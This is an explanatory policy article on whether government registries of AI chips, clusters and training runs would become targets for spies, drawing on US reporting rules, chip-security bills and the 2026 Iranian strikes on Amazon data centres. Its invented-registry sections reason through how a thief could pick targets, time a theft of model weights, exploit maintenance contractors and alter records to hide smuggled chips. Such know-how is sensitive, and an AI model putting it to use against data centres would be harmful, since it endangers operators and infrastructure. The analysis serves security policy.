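# Government registries of AI computing power as targets for espionage and data breaches

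## What a compute registry is and what it would record

A compute registry is a government-held record of AI chips, the clusters that companies build from them, and the large training runs that use those clusters, including their owners and locations. "Compute" is short for computing power. Researchers have proposed such registries as a way to enforce rules on AI, and between 2023 and 2025 the United States took some steps towards setting up a partial one. A registry would also interest foreign intelligence services, because a complete copy would show how much AI capacity a country has, where it is and what its owners plan to do with it. Some critics think the database is too dangerous to build. Others reply that much of its content is already publicly visible, and that the custodian (whoever stores the records and is responsible for their security) can protect the rest.

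### Chips, clusters and training runs

AI chips are processors for training or running AI models, and data centres use them by the thousand. Many are graphics processors (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens. During training, a model learns from data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Training takes more computing than any other stage of development, so developers link many chips into a cluster, networked closely enough to work on one training run.

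An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication. Analysts measure a training run by its total number of operations and a cluster by the number it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore has a peak speed of about 10^20 operations per second. Real runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent of peak, this cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. US officials chose 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^26 operations for training runs as the thresholds at which companies would have to report.

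*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes what has become the standard case for counting chips, even though people worry about the models. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, inspectors can count them, and only a handful of firms can make the advanced ones. A government that knows where the chips are can estimate who is able to train a powerful model, check whether exported chips have stayed with their approved buyers, and decide whom a safety rule should cover.

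The count is only a proxy for capability. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous while using little computing power, and a registry of large clusters would miss those.

### What the main designs would record

Proposals differ in what they count. A chip-level registry would give every AI chip an identifier and log its owner, its location and each later sale, much as a vehicle register does for cars. Its main use is against smuggling. If a buyer quietly resells a thousand chips to a company barred by export rules, an inspector who visits the registered address will find them missing. Sastry and colleagues list an international AI chip registry, as an illustration, among ways to make AI development visible to policymakers. The paper's nineteen contributors disagreed about which of the listed measures, if any, would be desirable.

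A cluster report covers a whole site. The operator, meaning the company or body that owns or runs the cluster, tells the government the cluster's location and speed but need not list individual chips. Training-run notices cover how the machines are used. A developer reports that it has carried out, or intends to carry out, a training run above a certain size. Chip records and cluster reports describe the hardware a country has, but a notice of a future run also describes a company's plans, which nobody could learn by inspecting the hardware.

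Private companies already hold much of the data a registry would use. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers record chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Each provider's records cover only its own business and leave out companies that run their own chips. A registry would combine the records across providers, which nobody does now.

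Later work, much of it from 2025, instead considers registries as a way for states that distrust one another to verify compliance with treaties limiting AI development. Ansari's survey of this literature includes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine chip registries with licences and hardware limits on the number of operations a chip may perform. Other proposals borrow from nuclear arms control and include an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

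Verifying a treaty requires more reliable data than domestic regulation does. Ansari finds that the compute rules of the European Union and the United States, and Britain's voluntary scheme, have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A rival state would hardly accept such figures. The obvious remedy is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations, but no usable version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and getting it onto enough chips another four. Until then, a registry would contain mostly what operators choose to report, perhaps checked by inspections, and its errors and omissions would mislead anyone who stole the data as much as the government.

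### The American attempt

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect two bodies of information. The first concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies developing them, or intending to, would have to report:

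- current and planned training, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting it
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws

The second concerned hardware. Any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would have to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

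The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, handled the work. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A rule it proposed that September in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, would have made the reporting an ongoing requirement. BIS relied on the legal authority of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry to support national defence.

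The rule would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have applied to any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order had set the network threshold at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS raised the network threshold and dropped the single-data-centre condition, so a cluster spread over several buildings could have qualified.

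Every quarter, companies over either threshold would have emailed BIS a notice listing, among other things, whatever they planned for the six months after its due date. BIS would then have sent each company questions, which had to cover the topics in the order, with 30 days to answer. The notice itself would have contained little, and most of the sensitive detail would have been in the answers. Companies would have had 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven to provide a clarification. Those with nothing further to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before they could stop filing.

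BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It described the information as "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. BIS had not settled the design of the database when it published the proposal, and it asked the public for advice on how to collect and store the information.

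BIS never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order nonetheless proved that compute reporting is administratively workable. That seems generous, since BIS ran one survey of a small group of companies it had chosen, and the quarterly system never operated.

### The position in December 2026

American lawmakers have since turned to chips that leave the country. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sold abroad. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), the department could order periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, accept certificates from an American company that controls the chips, or require location checks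 by "ping". In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

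As of 5 December 2026 the bill is close to becoming law, but its passage is still uncertain. Its sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it to the defence bill along with two other chip measures. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's was the last approval that congressional leaders needed, and they expected to publish the text within days. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group that follows the bills put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at as much as 65 per cent.

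None of the three bills, as Faisal describes them, would bring back cluster reports or training-run notices from operators in the United States. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The third, the Chip Security Act, comes closest to a registry because audits and location checks both generate records of which chips are where, but it covers American chips abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into chips would create new weaknesses in the chips themselves, regardless of what happens to the records.

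Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, is starting to gather such records itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another nearby. Faisal notes that the software can track processors for US government audits, so a private company may have something close to a chip-level registry before any government does.

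### The target-list objection

Three weeks after Biden signed the order, John Villasenor published the objection that has shaped the security debate since, in Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023). He objects partly to the reports on security measures. A jewellery shop is safe partly because thieves have to guess at its precautions, and a government file describing how each company guards its model weights would let attackers avoid that guesswork. Villasenor also worries about the list of clusters. An adversary planning a large cyberattack to disable American computing would want to know where the big clusters are and how powerful each one is. It would try to copy the list out of the government's network well before any conflict, and would then have what Villasenor calls "a target list for a future cyberattack".

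Villasenor doubts that the government could keep the registry secure, citing earlier breaches of federal and state databases. He blames old technology, limited budgets and insecure outside suppliers more than the staff. He also sees "no inherent need" for the government to hold detailed records of privately held computing, whereas a tax authority cannot work without tax records. If the Commerce Department must collect something, he argues, it should write its rules expecting foreign states to steal whatever it receives, and should therefore ask only for highly generalised information.

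The weakest step in Villasenor's argument is the claim about need. A government needs tax records because it collects taxes, and one that decides to regulate large training runs will likewise need some record of them. The advice to plan for theft is stronger and does not depend on that claim. BIS followed little of that advice. Its 2024 proposal still required answers on the physical and cybersecurity measures around training runs and model weights, in part because the executive order dictated those topics. How much damage a theft would do is harder to judge from the article, because Villasenor assumes the list would be valuable to an adversary and does not consider how much of it the adversary could already work out.

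### An invented registry

Real compute registries are either proposals or closed to the public, so an invented one is useful for working through the risks. Suppose that a country requires every sizeable operator to report, and that 15 of them do. Between them they run 100 sites, none with more than 100,000 chips, and 5 million chips in all. Three operators hold 1 million chips each, which means that each of them needs at least ten sites. The other twelve share the remaining 2 million, or about 167,000 apiece on average. The registry has one row per site, and a full row looks like this:

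| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | Operator A (one of the three largest) |
| Address | 4100 Quarry Road, Building 2, with map coordinates |
| Chip model and count | Model X, 80,000 chips |
| Peak speed | 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second |
| Power | 160 megawatts |
| Planned runs, next six months | One run of 5 × 10^26 operations, starting 1 March, lasting about 90 days |
| Security measures | Two-person rule for entry to the server hall; encrypted model weights on a network with no internet connection; remote maintenance by one named contractor |

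The address, speed, planned run and security measures correspond to information that section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect. The chip model and count come from the chip-level designs, and the power figure is included because electricity use is one of the few signs of a cluster that outsiders can measure. The invented law also covers smaller sites than the American proposal did. A Model X chip performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so a site would cross the proposal's threshold of 10^20 operations per second only above 50,000 chips, the average for a site in this registry.

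Several of the entries can be calculated from others. The chip count multiplied by the speed of one chip gives the peak speed. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so dividing the power figure by 2 kilowatts gives the approximate chip count. If the cluster works at 40 per cent of peak speed, the size of the planned run and the peak speed give the run's length. A custodian who blacked out the chip count but left the power figure would hide very little, because a reader could estimate the count from it.

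## What a stolen registry would tell an adversary

A spy who copied the invented registry could find some of its contents elsewhere, because company announcements, building permits and satellite images already reveal many large sites. The harm from a theft therefore depends on the records' marginal intelligence value, meaning what an adversary learns from them beyond what it could already find out. That value varies widely between fields. It is low for the address of a well-known data centre, which anyone can find, and higher for the start date of a company's next training run, which few outsiders know.

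### Estimating national capacity

Chip counts let an adversary work out how large a model a country could train, and how soon. A training run takes as long as the number of operations it requires divided by the cluster's working speed. At 40 per cent utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice), the cluster of 100,000 H100s in the previous section performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days.

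A registry would help an adversary most by revealing the number of chips. An outsider who knows that number only to within 30 per cent would estimate that the training run takes between 22 and 41 days. Manufacturers publish the speed of each chip, so the registry would only add which chip model is used.

A thief could calculate a site's utilisation even though no field records it. Operators have reason to keep this figure secret because it reflects how good their engineering is. In the sample row, Operator A expects to finish 5 × 10^26 operations in about 90 days, an average of 6.4 × 10^19 per second. That is about 40 per cent of the site's peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second.

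The reported size of a run is inexact because it depends on how the operator counts. In a Brookings article, Villasenor asks whether a company that does five test runs before the final one should count all six, and points out that a single multiplication can take very different numbers of operations depending on its precision. Unless the law settled such questions, two operators could report different sizes for the same work, and a thief could not tell that they had counted differently.

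A stolen registry would also reveal a country's total computing power and the size of its largest clusters. The total indicates how much AI the country can run for its companies and armed forces, while the size of the largest clusters limits the models it can train. The total alone can therefore mislead. If all 5 million chips in the invented registry were Model X, their combined peak speed would be 10^22 operations per second, enough in principle to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in seven hours at 40 per cent utilisation. In practice they could not do this, because the chips are spread across 100 sites, few of them linked closely enough to work together.

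BIS wanted its 2024 reporting rule to help the government judge whether it should stimulate AI development. According to the Federal Register notice, that required knowing how many American companies were developing powerful models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. A rival government with a copy of the data could make the same assessment and use it to decide how much to spend on its own chips or how hard to bargain over export controls.

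### Choosing a target and a time

Map coordinates are enough to aim a physical attack at a building. A hacker has little use for them and would learn more from the operator's name, the maintenance contractor and the security measures. Both kinds of attacker would want the chip counts, which show where an attack would do the most damage.

The power figure also points to a site's dependence on cooling and electricity. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that data centres rely on exposed cooling units, generators and gas turbines, and quotes an analyst who says that destroying some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. A site drawing 160 megawatts also needs a substantial grid connection. An attacker who cut it could stop the site without attacking the server hall, at least until backup power took over.

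Planned runs are probably the hardest field to obtain elsewhere. The run at Quarry Road starts on 1 March and should end around 30 May. An adversary that wanted to delay the model would attack during the run, although developers save copies of a model at intervals, so they would lose only the work since the last copy and the time needed for repairs. To steal the model, an adversary would wait until the end of May, when the weights were nearly finished.

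Knowing months ahead when a leading model's weights will be ready would help a thief prepare to steal them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy research group's report based on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, explains that the weights can run to terabytes, which makes them hard to copy out of a data centre unnoticed. The thief could use the time to set up a route out, perhaps through the separate network that staff use to manage the machines.

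### Suppliers and staff

The entry on security measures lists the people an intelligence service would need to get past. At Quarry Road, a single contractor does all the remote maintenance, and the contractor's network may be easier to break into than Operator A's. Under the two-person rule, recruiting one employee will not get a spy into the server hall. If the intelligence service had also stolen government personnel files, it might know which employees had debts or relatives abroad.

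Supplier names also help an attacker tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it, which IAPS lists among the most neglected threats. IAPS considers parts made in China especially risky and recommends that the US Commerce Department map which data centre components come from there. The map would help the government replace them, but a Chinese agency that stole it would learn which factories to target. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, so the same department could end up holding both the list of clusters and the list of their weak components.

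### Learning what the government has missed

A smuggling network would benefit most from a chip-level registry's errors, because they would reveal which diverted chips inspectors had not noticed. Suppose a country barred from buying advanced chips has obtained 3,000 through two resellers. The stolen registry still lists the first reseller's 2,000 chips at their approved address, but inspectors have marked the second's 1,000 as missing. The smugglers can then drop the second reseller and keep using the first. They could not learn this from satellite images, which don't show what inspectors know.

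An adversary could learn from both the sites that a stolen registry lists and those it omits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides treaty verification into checking a state's declared uses of computing power and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes looking for hidden data centres, partly through intelligence agencies. A state that had hidden a cluster could search a stolen registry to see whether the other side had found it. A registry could also expose its own government's secrets. If the law exempted military clusters from registration, a large data centre missing from the list would attract attention.

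### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

When Villasenor warned of a target list in 2023, no country was known to have deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. Iran did so on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it. Before dawn, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that a drone had landed nearby, whereas *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026) attributes the damage to debris from another strike.

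AWS divides each region into at least three availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that one can take over when another fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Banks, payment companies, delivery apps and ride-hailing services lost service. Another drone hit an AWS site in Bahrain on 1 April. Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, which Dubai's media office denied.

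In September AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. By then most customers had rebuilt their systems in other regions from backups or copies. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

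Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to find out what part such centres played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If that was the reason, Iran attacked without knowing what the site was used for. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Cloud companies do not publish their customers' names or where each customer's work runs, and they can move work between sites. The commentary suggests other motives, such as hurting the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place for American investment and disrupting daily life. A stolen compute registry would not have shown Iran whether enemy forces used the site, because it lists owners, chips and training runs but not cloud customers.

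About ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, published a list of roughly 30 sites that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". They belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. Desmarais writes that Tasnim chose most of them because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services in the region, and four because of alleged links to armed forces. Tasnim did not need a stolen database to compile the list. Many of the sites were ordinary offices in cities such as Tel Aviv and Dubai, whose addresses are easy to find.

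A later threat is harder to explain that way. On 3 April the Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is building for OpenAI near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site and moved from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-time footage, with a caption taunting Google for hiding the place. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the location was not publicly known and that two people familiar with the matter confirmed it. Neither outlet explains how Iran found the site. Satellite imagery is the most likely explanation, because the plans covered about 26 square kilometres of desert, but an informant or a stolen document would also fit.

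The strikes leave little doubt that a state at war will attack commercial data centres, and Iran may do so again. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads the country's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked AI sites in the region if Washington ordered new strikes. Rezaei also said that Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026). Iran's own data centres have also been hit. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah.

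The strikes give Villasenor's argument little support on the separate question of whether an attacker needs a stolen database. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* points out that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and that only four struck data centres. These buildings are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, so they may have been "hit because they could be hit". An attacker with that many drones and targets so close by has little need to rank sites by chip count.

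Knowing which sites are largest matters more to an attacker that can reach only a few. Suppose it can disable ten of the 100 sites in the invented registry. If it picked them at random, it would hit 500,000 chips on average, a tenth of the total. If it used the registry to pick the ten largest, it would hit at most a million, or a fifth, because no site has more than 100,000 chips. The stolen list would therefore at most double the damage, and it would add less if the attacker could already judge a site's size from its buildings. The advantage would be greater in a country with a few giant clusters among hundreds of small ones, but giant clusters are also the hardest to hide.

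The Emirates' response could make a list of sites more valuable. The Straits Times reports that officials are likely to replace most of the planned 5-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase, with a network of sites across the country, and are considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. A file of coordinates would be much more useful for finding a dozen smaller sites, some of them buried, than for finding one enormous campus, which is easy to locate without it.

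### How quickly the fields go out of date

The damage from a theft also depends on how long the stolen information stays true and whether the operator can change those facts once it learns of the theft.

| Field | Stays useful for | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Address and power connection | Years | Moving to a new site |
| Security measures and contractors | Months to years | New procedures or a new contractor |
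| Chip model and count | Months | The next large delivery of chips |
| Planned runs | Weeks | The start or end of the run, or a change of date |

Amazon began operating data centres in Bahrain in 2019 and in the Emirates in 2022, so an address recorded then could still have guided a drone in 2026. Chip counts and power capacity change much faster. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts should come online by the end of 2026, and the completed cluster will draw 1 gigawatt. A record made at the opening would by then give the right location but only about a fifth of the power. The date of a planned run is most useful just before the run begins. Anyone who stole the Quarry Road row in June would learn only that a run had probably finished. A series of old rows would still show how fast an operator was growing.

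A single theft and lasting access to the network do different kinds of harm. One stolen copy would show an adversary where the computing facilities are. That information stays accurate for years, and changing passwords after the theft would not protect it. To keep track of planned training runs, the adversary would have to copy the registry again after every round of reports, which under the BIS proposal meant every three months. Such lasting access is realistic, since IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed.

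### Altering records instead of stealing them

An intruder who can change the registry, and not just read it, can leave the government trusting false records. Theft alone leaves the records correct, so the government can still use them.

Suppose that smugglers remove 2,000 of the 80,000 chips at Quarry Road, and that an accomplice with access to the registry changes the count to 78,000 and the power figure from 160 to 156 megawatts. An inspector who counts the chips will find as many as the registry lists. In a chip-level registry, the accomplice would also have to delete the 2,000 identifiers or mark those chips as scrapped. The missing chips are 0.04 per cent of the country's total, too few to show up in any national figure. Deleting the site's whole row would remove it from the inspectors' list and hide the entire cluster.

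Smugglers often don't need to hack a registry, because registries rely mostly on what operators report and a dishonest operator can give a false number. Hacking becomes worthwhile when someone else has reported the truth. For example, if a seller reports delivering 80,000 chips and the buyer reports holding 78,000, the mismatch reveals the diversion unless an intruder changes the seller's entry.

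The best protection is evidence that an intruder cannot reach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes first locating chips through inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, then monitoring the chips with security cameras or secure on-chip mechanisms. Baker and colleagues would add power meters at data centres, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. Within a country, sales invoices and customs papers could serve the same purpose, provided that the custodian keeps copies off the registry's network.

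## What is already public, and what compiling it adds

Whether a stolen registry would reveal much that is new depends on how well outsiders can already measure AI sites. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and public documents. Its dataset covered 86 sites in September 2026, with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI data centers*. Anyone can download the dataset free, as *Overview* notes, so even an attacker with no budget starts with a partial list.

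### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

The analysts first have to find the site. News stories, company announcements and social media often name a county or city, and the analysts then search satellite images of the area. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding Amazon buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the structures there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

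The cooling units indicate how much power a site can use, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat that the units must remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to predict a unit's capacity from features visible from above, such as the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow that implies about 212 megawatts. Subtracting a small amount for heat from lighting and power supplies gives the IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment.

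Permits and company documents provide a check. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, although Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Permit documents may also give the address, the owner, blueprints and the number of buildings planned. Tax agreements and company reports sometimes add a power figure or a chip count. Epoch AI found six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

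The last step is to calculate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI estimates which companies own which chips, and assumes that a company installs new ones about three months after they are sold. A Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025 would therefore probably contain Nvidia's B200. Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, to get the number of chips. It then multiplies that number by the chip's published speed to get the site's speed, which it expresses in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

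Epoch AI gives any one estimate of IT power an 80 per cent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's estimates fell between 77 and 118 per cent of other available figures, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another causes bigger errors. An early estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

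For Quarry Road, the 160-megawatt site in the invented registry, an estimate that could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way would fall between 114 and 224 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is between 57,000 and 112,000 chips, compared with the 80,000 listed in the registry. An outsider who knew the size of the planned run would expect it to last between 65 and 127 days instead of 90. Such an estimate is good enough for choosing a target but too rough for predicting when the model's weights will be ready to steal.

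### The estimate for Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study of a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how well the method works in a rival country, without the regulatory filings that help at American sites (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Cottier and Bye started with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They ruled out the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

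Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. Some satellite images showed coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans, which meant the fans were turning, and another showed water vapour above a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for the three buildings, after adjusting for a report that only about 76 per cent of the area's server racks are in use.

No public source identifies the chips inside. Cottier and Bye estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on estimates of Huawei's chip sales and an assumed four months between sale and use. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

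The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. If all the chips could work on a single run of 10^26 operations, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for H100s, the run would take about 36 days on the central estimate, but 20 to 80 days would be consistent with the evidence. A registry entry would replace the range with one number. For some purposes the range is already narrow enough. Cottier and Bye conclude that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even at the top of the range it would have only about an eighth.

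National totals are easier to estimate than single sites, because some of the errors cancel. If the errors at 100 equally large sites were independent, an estimate of their combined power would usually be within 4 per cent of the truth. A mistake that affects every site, such as a wrong figure for the power each chip needs, would not cancel. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also lists an open database that uses customs and production data, rather than data on individual sites, to work out how many AI chips each country has. A foreign government that stole a registry would therefore learn less about the national total than about how the chips are divided among sites and companies.

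### What the public sources miss

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its dataset covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. It is unsure even of how much it is missing. The gaps follow from the method:

- Analysts usually guess the chip mix from what was on sale when a building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four types of Google's own chips on that basis.
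- Contracts for leased capacity are often secret, so the company using the chips may be unknown. Even ownership can be unclear: Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at one of the largest sites in China as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance".
- Sites of less than 100 megawatts attract little news coverage, and some larger ones are hard to measure. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips.
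- Satellite images can show that a building is nearly finished, but they can't show which model the operator will train there, or when.
- A fence is visible from above. Staff rules, network design and the name of the maintenance contractor are not.

In the invented registry, an average site has 50,000 chips and draws 100 megawatts, so roughly half of the sites might be small enough to escape notice. Even well-known sites can be hard to rank. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI lists Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana as the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranks it fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its data to companies. An attacker with money could therefore buy that data and compare it with Epoch AI's.

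Uncertainty about who uses computing power matters most to a government watching a rival. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total computing power from open sources, but argues that the United States cannot know how China uses it without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which cloud companies check and record who their clients are. A Chinese registry would be valuable to American intelligence for the same reason.

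### Disclosure laws that would change the comparison

Public sources may soon improve for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Americans are worried about electricity costs and water supplies, and lawmakers have responded with bills that would make data centres report what they use. The advocacy group ARI complains in *Information is Power* (2026) that energy analysts lack consumption figures for individual facilities. Some of the bills would make such figures public, while others would keep them confidential.

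U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), would make the most detail public. Every data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more would report its monthly electricity use, its peak demand, and its power usage effectiveness (the ratio of its total electricity use to the amount that reaches the computers). The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports online every year. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 25 megawatts corresponds to 12,500 chips, so the law would cover many of the smaller sites that Epoch AI misses.

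If the invented country passed such a law, the power figure in the registry would add almost nothing to what was already public. Anyone could look up Quarry Road's 160 megawatts, and anyone who knew the chip model could work out the chip count. The monthly figures could also reveal past training. Running at full power for 30 days would use 115,200 megawatt-hours, so a jump from 80,000 one month to 110,000 the next would suggest that a large run had begun. But operators would have until the end of the following year to file, and by then the run would be long over.

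S.5054 would also publish how much backup power each site has and how much fuel it stores, which the invented registry does not include. A saboteur could use those two figures to estimate how long a site would keep running after losing its grid connection. The bill allows national security exemptions only for data centres that serve the federal government. The big cloud companies all have federal customers, so officials might exempt many of the most important sites, but a purely commercial cluster would not qualify. The law firm King & Spalding considers the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends, although the issue may return in 2027 (*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, 2026).

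The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would add ownership to the public record. According to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026), the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, would collect and publish information on existing and proposed sites. Companies would have to disclose who owns each site and how much energy and water it uses. The ownership information would help outsiders most with sites built through little-known subsidiaries, though it might not reveal who rents the chips.

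Senator Dick Durbin's bill S.4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would change the public record much less, because the public would see only regional totals. It would require similar reports from sites of 25 megawatts or more, along with projections of their energy use for at least five years. The full reports would go to the states, and local governments could ask for copies. The projections would show where operators intend to grow, which alone makes the full reports worth stealing.

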